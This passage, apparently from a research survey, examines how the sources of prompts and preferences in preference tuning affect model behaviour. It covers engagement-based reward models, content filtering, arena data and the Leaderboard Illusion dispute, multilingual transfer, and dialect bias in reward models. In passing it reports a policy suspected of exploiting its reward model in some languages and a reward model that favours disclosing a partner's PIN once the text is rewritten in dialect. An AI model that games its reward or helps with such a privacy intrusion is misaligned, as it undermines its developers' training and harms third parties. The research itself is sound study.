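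Instead of hiring raters, they trained reward models on what users did after each reply, drawing on a dataset of 50 million partial conversations. One reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a different one, and a third whether both would happen. GPT-J wrote several candidates for each reply, four by default, and the app showed the one with the highest score. The team compared the three reward models with no reward model in a 30-day test on new users:

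| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most produced the smallest increase in returning users. So the choice of feedback signal changes which replies a reward model scores highest, even for a single kind of prompt.

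The experiment did not change GPT-J's weights. Choosing the best of four candidates can make any particular reply at most four times as likely, so it cannot produce behavior that the model never shows on its own. Irvine and colleagues also did not test their reward models outside companion chat.

In the simplest version of the engagement labels, a reply counts as engaging if the user writes back, so the last reply of every conversation counts as a failure. About 59 percent of WildChat conversations have only one exchange, so every answer in them would count against the model, including a correct translation that the user copied before leaving. A developer who applied this label to a mixed pool of conversations would probably teach the model to leave things unfinished.

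Role-play data could also affect answers to other prompts, even when the feedback is sound. In Im and Li's analysis, a preference pair has more influence on the answer to a new prompt if the model represents the two prompts in similar ways. A role-play usually begins with a description of a character, which makes it easy to distinguish from a request to fix a spreadsheet. Explicit content should therefore spread less than general habits such as a warm tone or a question at the end of each reply. This is a prediction, because none of the experiments described here varied the share of role-play while keeping the source of the answers fixed.

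Tuning on role-play may not settle how the model should behave even within role-play. Kieserman and colleagues found users who complained about characters taking unwanted sexual or violent turns, and many others who complained that there was too little such content. If two people start similar scenes but prefer opposite replies, a single reward model will tend toward a compromise unless the conversation shows which reply each person wants.

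### What filtering takes out of a pool

A developer who wants less sexual content can remove flagged conversations, but the number removed depends heavily on the rule for combining detectors. Removing WildChat exchanges in which either of two detectors flagged the user's message would take out about 276,000 of 2.6 million. Removing only those that both detectors flagged would take out about 98,000.

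Filtering whole conversations is especially hard on long fiction. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages, and a single flag removes the conversation. A question and its answer have a 2 percent chance of removal. A harmless story with 40 exchanges has 80 messages, and its chance is

$$1-0.99^{80}\approx55\%$$

This overstates the problem somewhat, because a classifier's mistakes tend to cluster in certain stories. Even so, the filter would remove harmless role-play far more often than harmless questions. Only about 15 percent of OpenRouter's role-play tokens carried the adult tag, so a developer who meant to remove sexual content could also lose a lot of ordinary storytelling. Romance and adventure plots that involve threats or violence can also trigger flags in other categories.

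Sexual health questions are at risk for a different reason: filters can mistake them for explicit requests. Suppose a pool of 100,000 prompts contains 5,000 explicit requests and 500 questions about contraception, infections or pain during sex. A filter that catches 80 percent of the explicit requests and wrongly flags 30 percent of the health questions would remove 4,150 prompts. That is only about 4 percent of the pool, but it includes 150 of the 500 health questions, and 1,000 explicit requests remain.

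If the 150 lost questions were a random selection, estimates of what raters prefer in such answers would only be about 20 percent less precise. But a classifier is more likely to flag blunt or slangy wording than clinical terms, so the remaining questions would disproportionately use clinical language. The pool would then barely cover questions from people who describe the same symptoms in everyday words.

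A developer who needs only prompts can avoid some of these losses by checking just the opening message. Zheng and colleagues point out that other models can write new answers to the prompts in a log, so a bad reply is no reason to discard the prompt. This would have mattered most for the early months of WildChat, when the chatbot's messages drew more flags than the users' did. But an innocent opening can lead to an explicit story, and a pool of opening prompts would not teach the model to handle that change.

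Filtering explicit requests out of WildChat probably brings it closer to the mix of prompts that a general assistant receives, except that the filter also removes some health questions. For a companion app, the same filter would make the data less like actual use.

Leaving out chat logs would avoid the filtering problem, but it would also lose the gains in general chat that came from real user queries in *Tulu 3*. A milder option is to cap the logs' share of the mix. If about 6 percent of WildChat prompts are sexual and the other sources contain none, Olmo 3's limit of 35 percent WildChat would hold sexual prompts to about 2 percent of the preference mix before any content filtering. The English-only filter that its developers used for reinforcement learning could raise or lower that share, depending on which languages people used for sexual requests.

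## Prompts from public model-comparison sites

An arena is a public site where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arenas therefore record both what people ask and which answers they prefer, while chat logs lack the preferences. The best-known arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. The LMSYS-Chat-1M log dates from the site's first months. In June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes in total.

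### Why people write arena prompts

Arena visitors receive no pay and no instructions about what to ask. They get free use of many models, and the format encourages them to test the models. A good test question is one that some models get wrong and the visitor can check at a glance, such as how many r's are in "strawberry". A request for a condolence letter is a poor test, since two competent models would probably both write an acceptable one. So visitors may well ask riddles on an arena that they would never need answered when using a model through their own account.

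The voter also wrote the prompt, so they know what they wanted, while a hired rater has to guess. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, which describes votes the site released in 2025, notes that almost no prompt recurs with another pair of models. If programmers vote for terse answers and novelists for long ones, the data cannot show whether the task or the person explains the difference. Community Alignment can separate the two better, because at least ten people judged each of its shared prompts.

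Arena also counts more than 700 million conversations, or about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Some of them may not have called for a vote, and some visitors presumably left once they had their answer. People who came to compare models are more likely to stay and vote, so test questions probably make up an even larger share of the site's preference pairs than of its traffic.

### What the released votes contain

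The 2025 release holds about 140,000 conversations from April to July of that year. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* gives the mix for votes cast after a redesign of the site in late May:

| Category | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Hard prompt | 37.3% |
| Coding | 25.8% |
| Instruction following | 21.0% |
| Multi-turn | 17.8% |
| Long query | 13.5% |
| Creative writing | 11.7% |
| Mathematics | 6.9% |

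A prompt can belong to several categories, so the shares add up to 134 percent. More than four in five conversations had only one exchange before the vote. The redesigned site lets visitors continue after voting with a new pair of models, which receive the earlier winning answer. About 30 percent of votes come from these continuations. The table includes only the first vote in each session, so the mix across all votes may differ.

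Coding's share on LMArena is about six times its share of ChatGPT messages, which OpenAI's researchers put at 4.2 percent for about the same period. The true gap is probably smaller, because LMArena tags any conversation that involves code and the ChatGPT figure leaves out work in coding tools. Still, these differences in definition seem unlikely to explain the whole sixfold gap.

The shares also depend on the language model that assigns the labels, which LMArena replaced during this period. It had tested the old and new classifiers on a small set of prompts, counting a label as correct if at least two of four stronger models agreed on it. Precision is the fraction of a classifier's labels that are correct, and recall is the fraction of true cases it finds. Together they give the share it will report:

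$$\text{reported share}=\text{true share}\times\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

For instruction following, the old classifier had a recall of 0.886 and a precision of 0.566, while the new one had a recall of 0.698 and a precision of 0.886. If the true share of these prompts stayed at 27 percent, switching classifiers would lower the reported share from 42 to 21 percent. LMArena attributes the drop it saw in this category to the new classifier. For hard prompts, the same calculation with a constant true share of 49 percent gives a rise in the reported share from 31 to 37 percent. Some of the "substantial increase" that LMArena reports in hard prompts could therefore come from the change of classifier. These figures assume that the error rates from the small test hold for the site's traffic.

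The growth in coding looks more reliable because LMArena does not list coding among the categories it compared. According to slides by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues in *Chatbot Arena*, the project's research paper, coding made up 280,000 of the first 1.5 million votes, or 19 percent. More recent figures may differ again. In a June 2026 post on evaluating agents, Arena wrote that the range of tasks people give agents "has greatly expanded".

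*Arena Explorer*, by Tang, Angelopoulos and Chiang, clustered about 52,000 English prompts from mid-2024 after removing duplicates. The largest groups were programming, creative writing, and puzzles and mathematics. Their sizes depended on which program measured similarity between prompts. One merged questions about AI into the programming group, making it very large, and another kept them separate. The eight largest clusters within creative writing included parody adventures set in the video game *Genshin Impact*. A few users could account for a cluster like that, since removing duplicates leaves in different requests on the same theme.

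### Languages and repeated prompts

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 1.8 million Arena votes and found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 percent in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025. Russian grew from 1 to 15.7 percent by December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4 percent in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, but had dropped to 6.2 percent by January 2025. The new leaderboard may have drawn Chinese-speaking visitors, in which case a change to one page of the site altered the language mix within weeks.

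By mid-2025, LMArena's data covered more than 100 languages, with slightly over half of the prompts in English. As in WildChat, the English share is close to ChatGPT's, but Russian is more prominent than it is in ChatGPT. Free access probably drew Russian speakers to WildChat, and it may have drawn them to LMArena too.

An arena can also recruit speakers of a particular language. The French government opened one in October 2024 for a mainly French-speaking public, with plain explanations for people new to the subject. *compar:IA* (2026) reports that the site had gathered over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026, and that other arenas remain heavily concentrated in English. A similar site in Swahili could represent people like the letter-writer in Mombasa, if enough of them used it.

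Many arena prompts are repeats. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* looked at 355,575 votes from May to December 2024 and found that about 75 percent of each day's prompts differed significantly from any on an earlier day. The repeats were largely greetings. First-time visitors often type "hello", according to LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024). LMSYS, which ran the site at the time, began to filter such prompts so they would not distort the rankings.

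Singh and colleagues measured repetition in 197,217 single-exchange conversations that the site had sent to models from Cohere, the company where most of the team worked. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20 percent on average. In January, 7.3 percent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word.

Filtering also changes the other shares. If a fifth of raw prompts are duplicates, none involving code, a coding share of 25.8 percent in the cleaned data corresponds to 20.6 percent of the raw prompts. A company that serves its own model to the arena receives the raw prompts, including greetings, which are less demanding overall than the cleaned release that researchers download.

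Other gaps come from the sites' rules and users. Arena limits prompts to 12,000 characters, or about 2,000 English words, which excludes questions about a full contract or a large program. Singh and colleagues also mention a release of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that refer to Chaucer.

### How Arena-Hard narrows the mix

Arena-Hard is a fixed test of 500 English prompts taken from the site. Its makers chose prompts that score well on criteria such as domain knowledge, complexity and problem-solving. A language model judges the answers in place of human voters. Developers use the test because it is quick and predicts arena rankings closely, with Singh and colleagues citing a correlation of 98.6 percent.

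Selecting for difficulty changes the mix. A category's share after selection depends on its share before and on how often its prompts pass:

$$p'(k)=\frac{p(k)\,s(k)}{\sum_j p(j)\,s(j)}$$

Here $s(k)$ is the fraction of prompts of kind $k$ that meet the criteria. Suppose coding makes up 26 percent of prompts, creative writing 12 percent and everything else 62 percent. If 10 percent of the coding prompts, 2 percent of the creative writing prompts and 3 percent of the rest pass (these rates are invented), coding makes up 55 percent of the test and creative writing 5 percent. The criteria also remove all greetings and all prompts in Russian or Chinese.

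These criteria favor tasks with demanding technical content. A condolence letter can be hard to write well, but it would probably fail the selection because it requires little domain knowledge and involves little conventional problem-solving. Arena-Hard is therefore further from ordinary chatbot use than the arena prompts it was drawn from.

### An experiment on the arena share

Singh and colleagues tested the effect of adding arena data to a model's training data. Using supervised fine-tuning with identical settings, they trained three versions of the 7-billion-parameter base model behind one of Cohere's model families. The training examples came from two pools. One held samples from arena battles, in which two models answer a visitor's prompt, and the other was a private collection that focused on instruction following, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code. The arena pool supplied 0,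 30 and 70 percent of the examples for the three versions, and the private pool supplied the rest.

The team trained each version for 1,300 steps on batches of 128 examples, about 166,000 examples in total. About 50,000 of these came from the arena in the 30 percent version, and about 116,000 in the 70 percent version. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers to the Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model of similar size. To check other abilities, the team ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

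| Arena share of training data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's headline gain of 112 percent is the relative increase from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, or 26.4 percentage points. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance variation in the choice of prompts cannot explain the overall gain. The team trained each version only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs. This uncertainty matters more for the smaller step from 42.7 to 49.9 percent.

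Nearly three quarters of the gain came with the first 30 percent of arena data, so a developer could get most of the benefit without letting arena prompts dominate the pool. This also fits the idea that adding a missing kind of request helps more than adding more of a kind that is already well covered.

However, adding arena examples changed the answers the model learned to imitate as well as the prompts. The description of the setup does not specify which models wrote those answers or whether the team kept only the winning ones. If many came from the strong models on the site, the version with more arena data also learned from better answers, or at least from answers in a style GPT-4o rated highly. A cleaner test would have one model write new answers to the prompts in both pools. The team may not have used the votes in training, so the result applies only indirectly to preference tuning.

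### Overfitting or useful practice

Singh and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of overfitting to the arena's prompts. Their main evidence is that the gain on Arena-Hard did not carry over to MMLU. They add that prompts recur from month to month, so one month's data helps predict the next month's test.

Repeated prompts can explain only part of the 26.4-point gain. Suppose a quarter of the Arena-Hard prompts had close matches in the training data, in line with Arena's finding on repeats, and training took the model from winning 23.5 percent of those comparisons to winning all of them. That would add only 19 points. Repeats probably contributed far less than that, because the common ones are greetings, which a test of hard prompts excludes.

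MMLU is also a weak check. It mostly measures knowledge gained in pretraining, and a short round of fine-tuning on conversations is unlikely to add much knowledge of law or chemistry, even if it makes the model better at explaining both. MMLU scores fell slightly, but the 30 percent version scored lowest. If arena data harmed general ability, the 70 percent version should have done worst. The paper's appendix describes the three scores as "very similar".

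The data may simply have taught the model to answer open-ended requests. The other pool focused on particular skills, so the 0 percent version may have been trained on few ordinary questions from the public. The real user queries that helped general chat in *Tulu 3* did not have to come from an arena. If so, part of the improvement would also appear with prompts from WildChat or donated ChatGPT histories.

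No test has yet settled whether training on these prompts was useful practice or overfitting. A gain on WildChat prompts as large as the one on Arena-Hard would support useful practice, and no gain there would support overfitting. Human raters would have to confirm either result, in case the model had mainly learned to write responses that GPT-4o rates highly. Until then, "specialization" seems a better word than "overfitting", because the model improved greatly on prompts like those it had trained on and there is little evidence that it got worse elsewhere.

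### The operators' reply

Arena published a rebuttal rejecting the 112 percent claim. Arena called the experiment "not representative of Chatbot Arena" because it used a static benchmark with 500 prompts, a language model as judge and no human labels. This description of the experiment is accurate. Nobody entered the three versions in the arena, so their effect on real votes is unknown.

Singh and colleagues could answer that Arena-Hard predicts arena rankings almost perfectly, with a correlation of 98.6 percent, which makes some gain in the arena plausible. The size of that gain is uncertain because the correlation comes from comparing models that developers had trained in the usual ways, and it may not hold for a model trained to do well on one of the two. Similarly, marks on a mock exam may predict students' final marks very well, but less well for a student who has practiced on last year's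 mock papers.

LMArena also defends the use of its data in principle, writing that when it helps models adapt to "millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This is a reasonable goal if voters ask for much the same things as the people who will use the model. They may come close for a coding assistant, but the match is poorer for a general chatbot, since about a quarter of the votes concern code while a large share of chatbot users want practical advice.

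Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard, and Singh and colleagues disclose that their experience submitting models led to the study. Arena has become a business that reports $100 million in annualized revenue.

### Influence without training on the votes

Arena prompts can affect a model even if its developer never trains on the released votes. LMArena says it gives model providers 20 percent of the data. Singh and colleagues point out that a company serving its own model receives every prompt sent to that model, and they estimate that Google and OpenAI have each received about a fifth of all arena data. A company could use these prompts to decide how much of each subject to put in its own pool, or have a model write similar prompts. Singh and colleagues think this is likely, though they have no direct evidence of how any laboratory uses the data.

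Developers can also use the arena to choose among finished models. Singh and colleagues counted 27 unreleased Meta models on the site in the weeks before Llama 4. LMArena described Llama 4's public entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena disagrees with Singh and colleagues about how much a company gains by testing many versions and releasing the one that scores highest. It estimates that luck adds around 11 points to that version's rating after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and says this boost disappears as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues reply that the versions usually differ in real ability, in which case the advantage lasts. LMArena regards that as the benchmark working as intended, since the company has found its best model.

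Whether a company has found its best model depends on the mix of prompts. In a made-up example, version A beats version B on 65 percent of coding prompts and 46 percent of everything else. If coding is 26 percent of the mix, A wins 50.9 percent of comparisons and the company releases it. If coding is 5 percent, A wins only 47 percent, so most of the people who use the finished chatbot for other things would have been better served by B. *Arena Explorer* found real reversals of this kind. Claude did better than Google's Gemini on programming but worse on creative writing.

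## Uneven help across languages and dialects

Many prompt pools are mostly English, which could disadvantage people who write in Swahili in two ways. Tuning could make the model's Swahili answers worse, or it could improve them less than it improves the English answers. The gap between the languages widens in both cases, but only in the first would Swahili writers have been better off without the tuning.

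### Changing only the language of the prompts

*RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024) is the best-controlled test of language mix in preference tuning. The researchers started from Aya 23 8B, a model pretrained and fine-tuned on 23 languages but not preference-tuned. They used about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT and machine translations of those prompts into the other 22 languages, so they could change the language while keeping the range of topics much the same.

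The team tuned the model in two ways, by direct preference optimization on fixed pairs and by reinforcement learning with a reward model. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each tuned model with the starting model on 200 test prompts per language. It could declare a tie, so the table gives the tuned model's lead, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses:

| Preference prompts | Direct: English | Direct: other 22 languages | Reinforcement: English | Reinforcement: other 22 languages |
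|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only, 50,000 | 18.5 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 7.4 |
| Five languages, 50,000 | 22.0 | 3.9 | 25.0 | 18.3 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 23 languages, 230,000 | 26.5 | 10.5 | 18.0 | 16.3 |

The five languages were English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese, with 10,000 prompts each. The figures for the other 22 languages were calculated from the English results and the published averages over all 23. Under reinforcement learning, the published average for plain win rates was 46.4 percent with English-only prompts, 54.4 percent with five languages, and 54.0 percent with all 23 languages and the same budget. Under direct optimization, the corresponding averages were 43.3, 43.8 and 47.0 percent.

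Adding four languages to the English preference data also helped languages that were still missing from it. The model tuned with reinforcement learning on all five languages won 54.9 percent of comparisons in the other 18, a lead of 19.4 points. When tuned on English prompts alone, it won 46.3 percent in the 22 missing languages, a lead of about 7 points.

The reinforcement learning runs are better evidence about prompts than the runs on fixed pairs. In the fixed pairs, one answer came from a multilingual model writing directly in the language, and the other was usually a machine translation of an English answer. The reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91 percent of the time. Pairs in German or Turkish could therefore train the policy to avoid text that sounds translated, while English pairs could not. Reinforcement learning used only the prompts and kept the same reward model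 throughout, so at a budget of 50,000 the main difference between runs was the language of the prompts.

With 200 prompts, each English lead has a standard error of about 6 points, so the drop from 18.5 to 8.0 under direct optimization could be partly chance. Dang and colleagues attribute the drop to interference between languages. The averages over 22 languages should be more reliable than the English results, although translations of the same 200 prompts are not independent tests.

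More data did not always help. The reinforcement learning run with 230,000 prompts got worse after half a pass through the data, and Dang and colleagues suspect that the policy had learned to exploit the reward model in languages where this was easier. On average, the reward model agreed with GPT-4 Turbo about as often across the 23 languages (87.3 percent) as in English (87.9 percent), but that check used answers from other models, not from a policy in training.

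Aya 23 had already learned all 23 languages, so each "missing" language was absent only from the preference stage. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about languages the model barely knows. The prompts were also translations of what English-speaking ShareGPT users asked, so the experiment leaves out differences in what speakers of other languages ask for.

### Later studies of transfer

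*CAPO* (2025), a paper on a related tuning method, reports that Dang and colleagues and several other teams never released their multilingual preference data, so an exact repeat would be difficult. The nearest later test in preference tuning is *CroCo* (2026), which compared English data with translated data in six target languages on the model EuroLLM-9B. With one way of building preference pairs, translated pairs beat English ones in four of the six languages according to the paper's text, or five according to a table caption. The largest difference was in Italian, where translated pairs raised the score by 3.6 points and English pairs lowered it by 0.7.

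This only partly supports the earlier finding. Another way of choosing the training data produced roughly no net change, and supervised fine-tuning lowered Italian performance by 7.6 points with translated data, compared with 4.7 with English data. *CroCo* attributes the larger drop to translation errors. A developer who fills a gap in the pool with translated examples may therefore lose more from their poor quality than they gain from the added language, at least when the model is trained to imitate them.

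Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, tested far more combinations, but on puzzles with checkable answers. They trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, with a separate run for each of 11 languages and one that drew on all 11 equally. The table shows average gains in accuracy on new examples of the trained tasks, in percentage points:

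| Language of training prompts | Gain in English | Gain in Swahili | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 25.9 | 17.3 | 8.6 wider |
| 11 languages equally | 23.8 | 20.7 | 3.1 wider |
| Swahili only | 20.4 | 32.2 | 11.8 narrower |

Training on English prompts alone improved Swahili performance a little over half as much as training on Swahili prompts did. On tasks absent from training, the difference was smaller, with gains of 5.9 points from English prompts and 7.4 from Swahili prompts. Spanish prompts helped French almost as much as French prompts did. How much a language needs its own prompts therefore seems to depend on how well the model already handles it and which other prompts are in the pool.

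These runs rewarded the models for reasoning in English even when the prompt was in Swahili. That makes transfer easier than it would be for a task like writing a letter in Swahili. Dobler and colleagues also ran each combination only once and did not use reward models trained on preferences.

Leaving English out of the prompt pool also hurt performance. On difficult mathematics outside the training tasks, Qwen3-4B lost about 16 points in the training language and 21 in other languages, averaged over the 11 single-language runs. English prompts mostly prevented such losses across the affected models. The multilingual mix, in which one eleventh of the prompts were English, did so less reliably. The team trained without a KL penalty and notes that one might have reduced the losses.

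Two other studies found that transfer varies by task and language. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) reports that adding languages to reasoning data improved transfer without the expected interference, but only in some cases. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested models trained to make decisions such as what a user intends or when to call a tool. Training on English data for several new tasks raised accuracy on mathematics in Tamil from 55.7 to 84.3 percent, with no Tamil examples of the task. Training on English retrieval data, however, lowered Tamil retrieval from 93.7 to 67.0 percent, while English stayed within 3 points of its earlier level.

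### Released models before and after tuning

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared released chat models with their base models and, where available, the fine-tuned versions in between. The chat models were Llama 2 Chat and Tülu 2 (a predecessor of Tulu 3), both built on Llama 2, and Starling and Zephyr, both built on Mistral. People use these models, but the developers had changed many things at once.

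To test dialects, models had to guess a secret word from the transcript of a game in which one player gives hints to another. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Mistral's base model guessed correctly about 8 percent of the time for each dialect. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian in the version that became Zephyr. The gains were 36.3, 27.9 and 20.3 points in the version that became Starling. Across the models, the largest gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. The later preference tuning changed little, though it significantly improved Zephyr on American English.

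Part of this gap may have existed before tuning without showing in the scores. Suppose a model understands 40 percent of the American games and 25 percent of the Indian ones, but gives a usable guess only 20 percent of the time, so it scores 8 and 5 percent. If tuning raises the rate of usable guesses to 90 percent, the scores become 36 and 22.5 percent, and the gap grows from 3 points to 13.5 without any change in the model's understanding of either dialect. The reported gap before tuning was smaller than 3 points, so this is probably not the whole explanation, but small differences are hard to measure when scores are so low. The games also came from different speakers, whose hints may have differed in more than dialect.

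Ryan and colleagues used two tests in English, Arabic, Bengali, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Russian, Swahili and Telugu. In one, the model answered multiple-choice questions about a passage, and in the other, it extracted an answer from a passage. Tülu 2 improved on the multiple-choice test in all nine languages and on the extraction test in six, even though its developers had meant to train it on English.

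Language identification showed that 13.1 percent of Tülu's fine-tuning data was in languages other than English, and most of this came from ShareGPT. Zephyr's fine-tuning data was 99.9 percent English, and it got significantly worse at extraction in six of the nine languages. Ryan and colleagues conclude that the small multilingual share explains Tülu's gains. Results from Starling support this conclusion. Starling has the same base model as Zephyr, but it was trained on some of Tülu's multilingual sources and improved at extraction in most languages.

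However, the languages that improved only loosely match the languages in the data. Of the eight tested languages besides English, only Korean, Russian and Indonesian were among Tülu's ten most common. The other five, Arabic, Bengali, Finnish, Swahili and Telugu, each made up less than 0.3 percent of the data, yet reading comprehension improved in all of them. Either a few examples were enough or the skill transferred from other languages. The test may make transfer easy because the model only has to choose a letter from A to D in every language. The fine-tuning sets also differed in their tasks. Tülu's included Flan, a collection of existing language-task datasets rewritten as instructions, which may have helped with both tests regardless of language.

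The clearest absolute loss was in Bengali. All four chat models were less accurate than their base models at extracting answers from Bengali passages, by 12.7 points for Llama 2 Chat, 9.7 for Zephyr, 8.2 for Tülu and 0.8 for Starling. Tülu's data contained 71 Bengali examples among about 1.3 million, and Zephyr's contained none. This scarcity is consistent with the loss but can't fully explain it, because Tülu's reading comprehension in Bengali improved with the same 71 examples.

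### A reward model's opinions about countries

Tuning also moved the models' survey answers toward American opinion. Ryan and colleagues used 245 questions that pollsters asked in seven countries, and measured how closely each model's answer probabilities matched each country's responses. Llama 2's base model matched Nigerian answers better than American ones by 2.5 points, while the chat version matched American answers better by 3.5 points. The models also moved toward American answers relative to those from Jordan and China, but not significantly relative to those from Germany or Australia.

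The team then examined the reward model behind Starling. They used the names of 181 countries as answers to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and ranked the countries by score. The rankings correlated closely with Americans' answers to Gallup polls (0.93 for 2017 and 0.85 for 2023). Starling itself was tuned to earn high scores from this reward model, but its rankings had little in common with the reward model's and stayed close to those of the other models built on Mistral.

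Ryan and colleagues attribute this to the training prompts. The tuning objective implies that if no prompt asks for an opinion about a country, the reward model's opinions about countries are never used. But they did not report checking the prompts for such questions. Starling's preference tuning also had little effect on the dialect task, so it may have been too weak to change opinions about countries even if the prompts had covered them. The team measured Starling's opinions by the probabilities it gave to prepared sentences, so the results may differ from what it would write if a user asked.

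If the comparisons contained few questions about countries, the reward model probably learned its rankings elsewhere. Developers usually build reward models from language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* found that ten open reward models favored different values depending on their base model. Those built on Llama preferred language about agency, while those built on Gemma preferred communion. A reward model can therefore have strong preferences on subjects its raters never judged.

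The same sharing of knowledge can be useful between languages. Dang and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models trained on preferences in one language could judge answers in others. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) applies this idea by using a model tuned on English preference pairs to score answers in another language, with the instruction given in English. This could reduce the need for raters in each language. But if Swahili speakers want a more formal condolence letter than English speakers do, a score learned from English preferences cannot reflect that.

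### Reward models and African American Language

Dialects allow a more direct test of reward models, because a text can be reworded in another dialect with nearly the same meaning. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) did this with African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard test of reward models, each with a better and a worse answer, and used two programs to rewrite all the text in the dialect. One applied ten grammar rules, and the other changed spellings to reflect pronunciation.

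All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often after the rewriting. Accuracy fell by 4 points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, a user asks for their partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model preferred a refusal in mainstream English but the answer "1234" after the rewriting.

The example also shows a weakness of the test. The rewriting turned "the" into "deh" throughout the refusal, while "1234" contained nothing to rewrite. If such odd spellings lower a score, long answers lose more points than short ones, and accuracy falls even if the reward model does not penalize the dialect as people actually write it. Speakers of the dialect had rated the spelling program only moderately for naturalness, at 3.01 out of 5 on social media posts.

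On the main test, which used rewritten text, every reward model scored mainstream English higher than the dialect, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. On 2,365 dialect texts paired with mainstream versions by human writers, six reward models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored the dialect higher, and two showed no clear difference. Most of these texts were social media posts without a prompt, so they are less like the answers that reward models normally judge. Even so, the mixed result suggests that unnatural rewriting caused much of the large difference on the main test.

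Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten newer reward models on reasoning problems written in mainstream English and in the dialect. The preferences were small and depended on the task. On average, the models favored mainstream English for algorithms and the dialect for logic and planning. However, Yang kept the answer fixed and changed the dialect of the problem, and a difference in score between two prompts may have no effect on tuning.

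Missing prompts could plausibly cause the drop in accuracy. Mire and colleagues ran a dialect classifier on the public datasets behind most of their reward models. On average, the classifier gave text in these datasets a probability of 0.05 to 0.08 of being African American Language, compared with 0.39 for text that people had written in the dialect. A reward model trained on such data has almost no examples from which to learn to tell good answers from bad ones in the dialect.

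Raters' judgments are a less likely direct cause, because raters who rarely saw answers in the dialect had few chances to mark them down. Their judgments could still have an indirect effect if they usually prefer polished, formal prose, because the reward model may then give lower scores to any text that looks informal. This could help explain why all 17 reward models, given a prompt rewritten in the dialect, scored an answer in mainstream English above one in the dialect. Adding prompts in the dialect would not change this preference if models still wrote every candidate answer in mainstream English. It is also not clear that this preference is a fault, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot that used it less desirable than one that did not.

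Some of the difficulty begins in pretraining, before any preference data is used. Yang found that nine base models all predicted problems written in the dialect less well than the same problems in mainstream English, giving each next piece of text a little over half the probability, on average, that they gave in the mainstream version. In pretraining, the two versions of a problem would also adjust a model's parameters in less similar ways than two unrelated mainstream problems would. What a model learns from mainstream English may therefore carry over to the dialect less readily than the shared vocabulary suggests, though Yang trained no models to test this. Neither study varied the amount of dialect in a reward model's training data, which would be necessary to separate the effect of the prompts from the other causes.

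### Absolute quality and the gap to English

Most of these results fit the milder reading, that English-heavy tuning improves other languages but improves English more. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, English-only prompts produced average gains outside English. In Dobler and colleagues' experiment, they produced gains in every language on the tasks used in training. Indian and Nigerian English improved along with American English in the models built on Mistral. The gap did widen in many of these cases, which fits the harsher reading, but absolute quality usually did not fall.

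Bengali extraction and Tamil retrieval got worse in absolute terms after fine-tuning, as did extraction in most languages for the model fine-tuned almost entirely on English. In Tamil, English data improved mathematics, where the model had been weak, but hurt retrieval, which it had already done well. This suggests that English-only tuning may be safer for teaching a new skill than for retraining one that already works in several languages. Developers could check for such losses by testing each language separately before and after tuning, since an average over languages would hide them.

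By itself, the gap between gains in English and in other languages can also be a poor guide to which prompt pool is better. Under direct optimization, Dang and colleagues' model with 50,000 prompts in 23 languages beat its starting point by 8 points in English and 10 in other languages. With 230,000 prompts, the leads were 26.5 and 10.5 points. A developer who tried only to keep the gains equal would choose the smaller pool, even though the larger one helped much more in English and slightly more in other languages.

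With a fixed budget, more prompts in one language mean fewer in the others, but the resulting loss can be small. In Dobler and colleagues' runs, replacing English-only prompts with an equal mix of 11 languages lowered English scores on the trained tasks by 2.1 points and raised Swahili scores by 3.4. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends partly on how many people use the model in each language, and on whether the Swahili gain turns unusable answers into usable ones.

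## Uneven help across kinds of task

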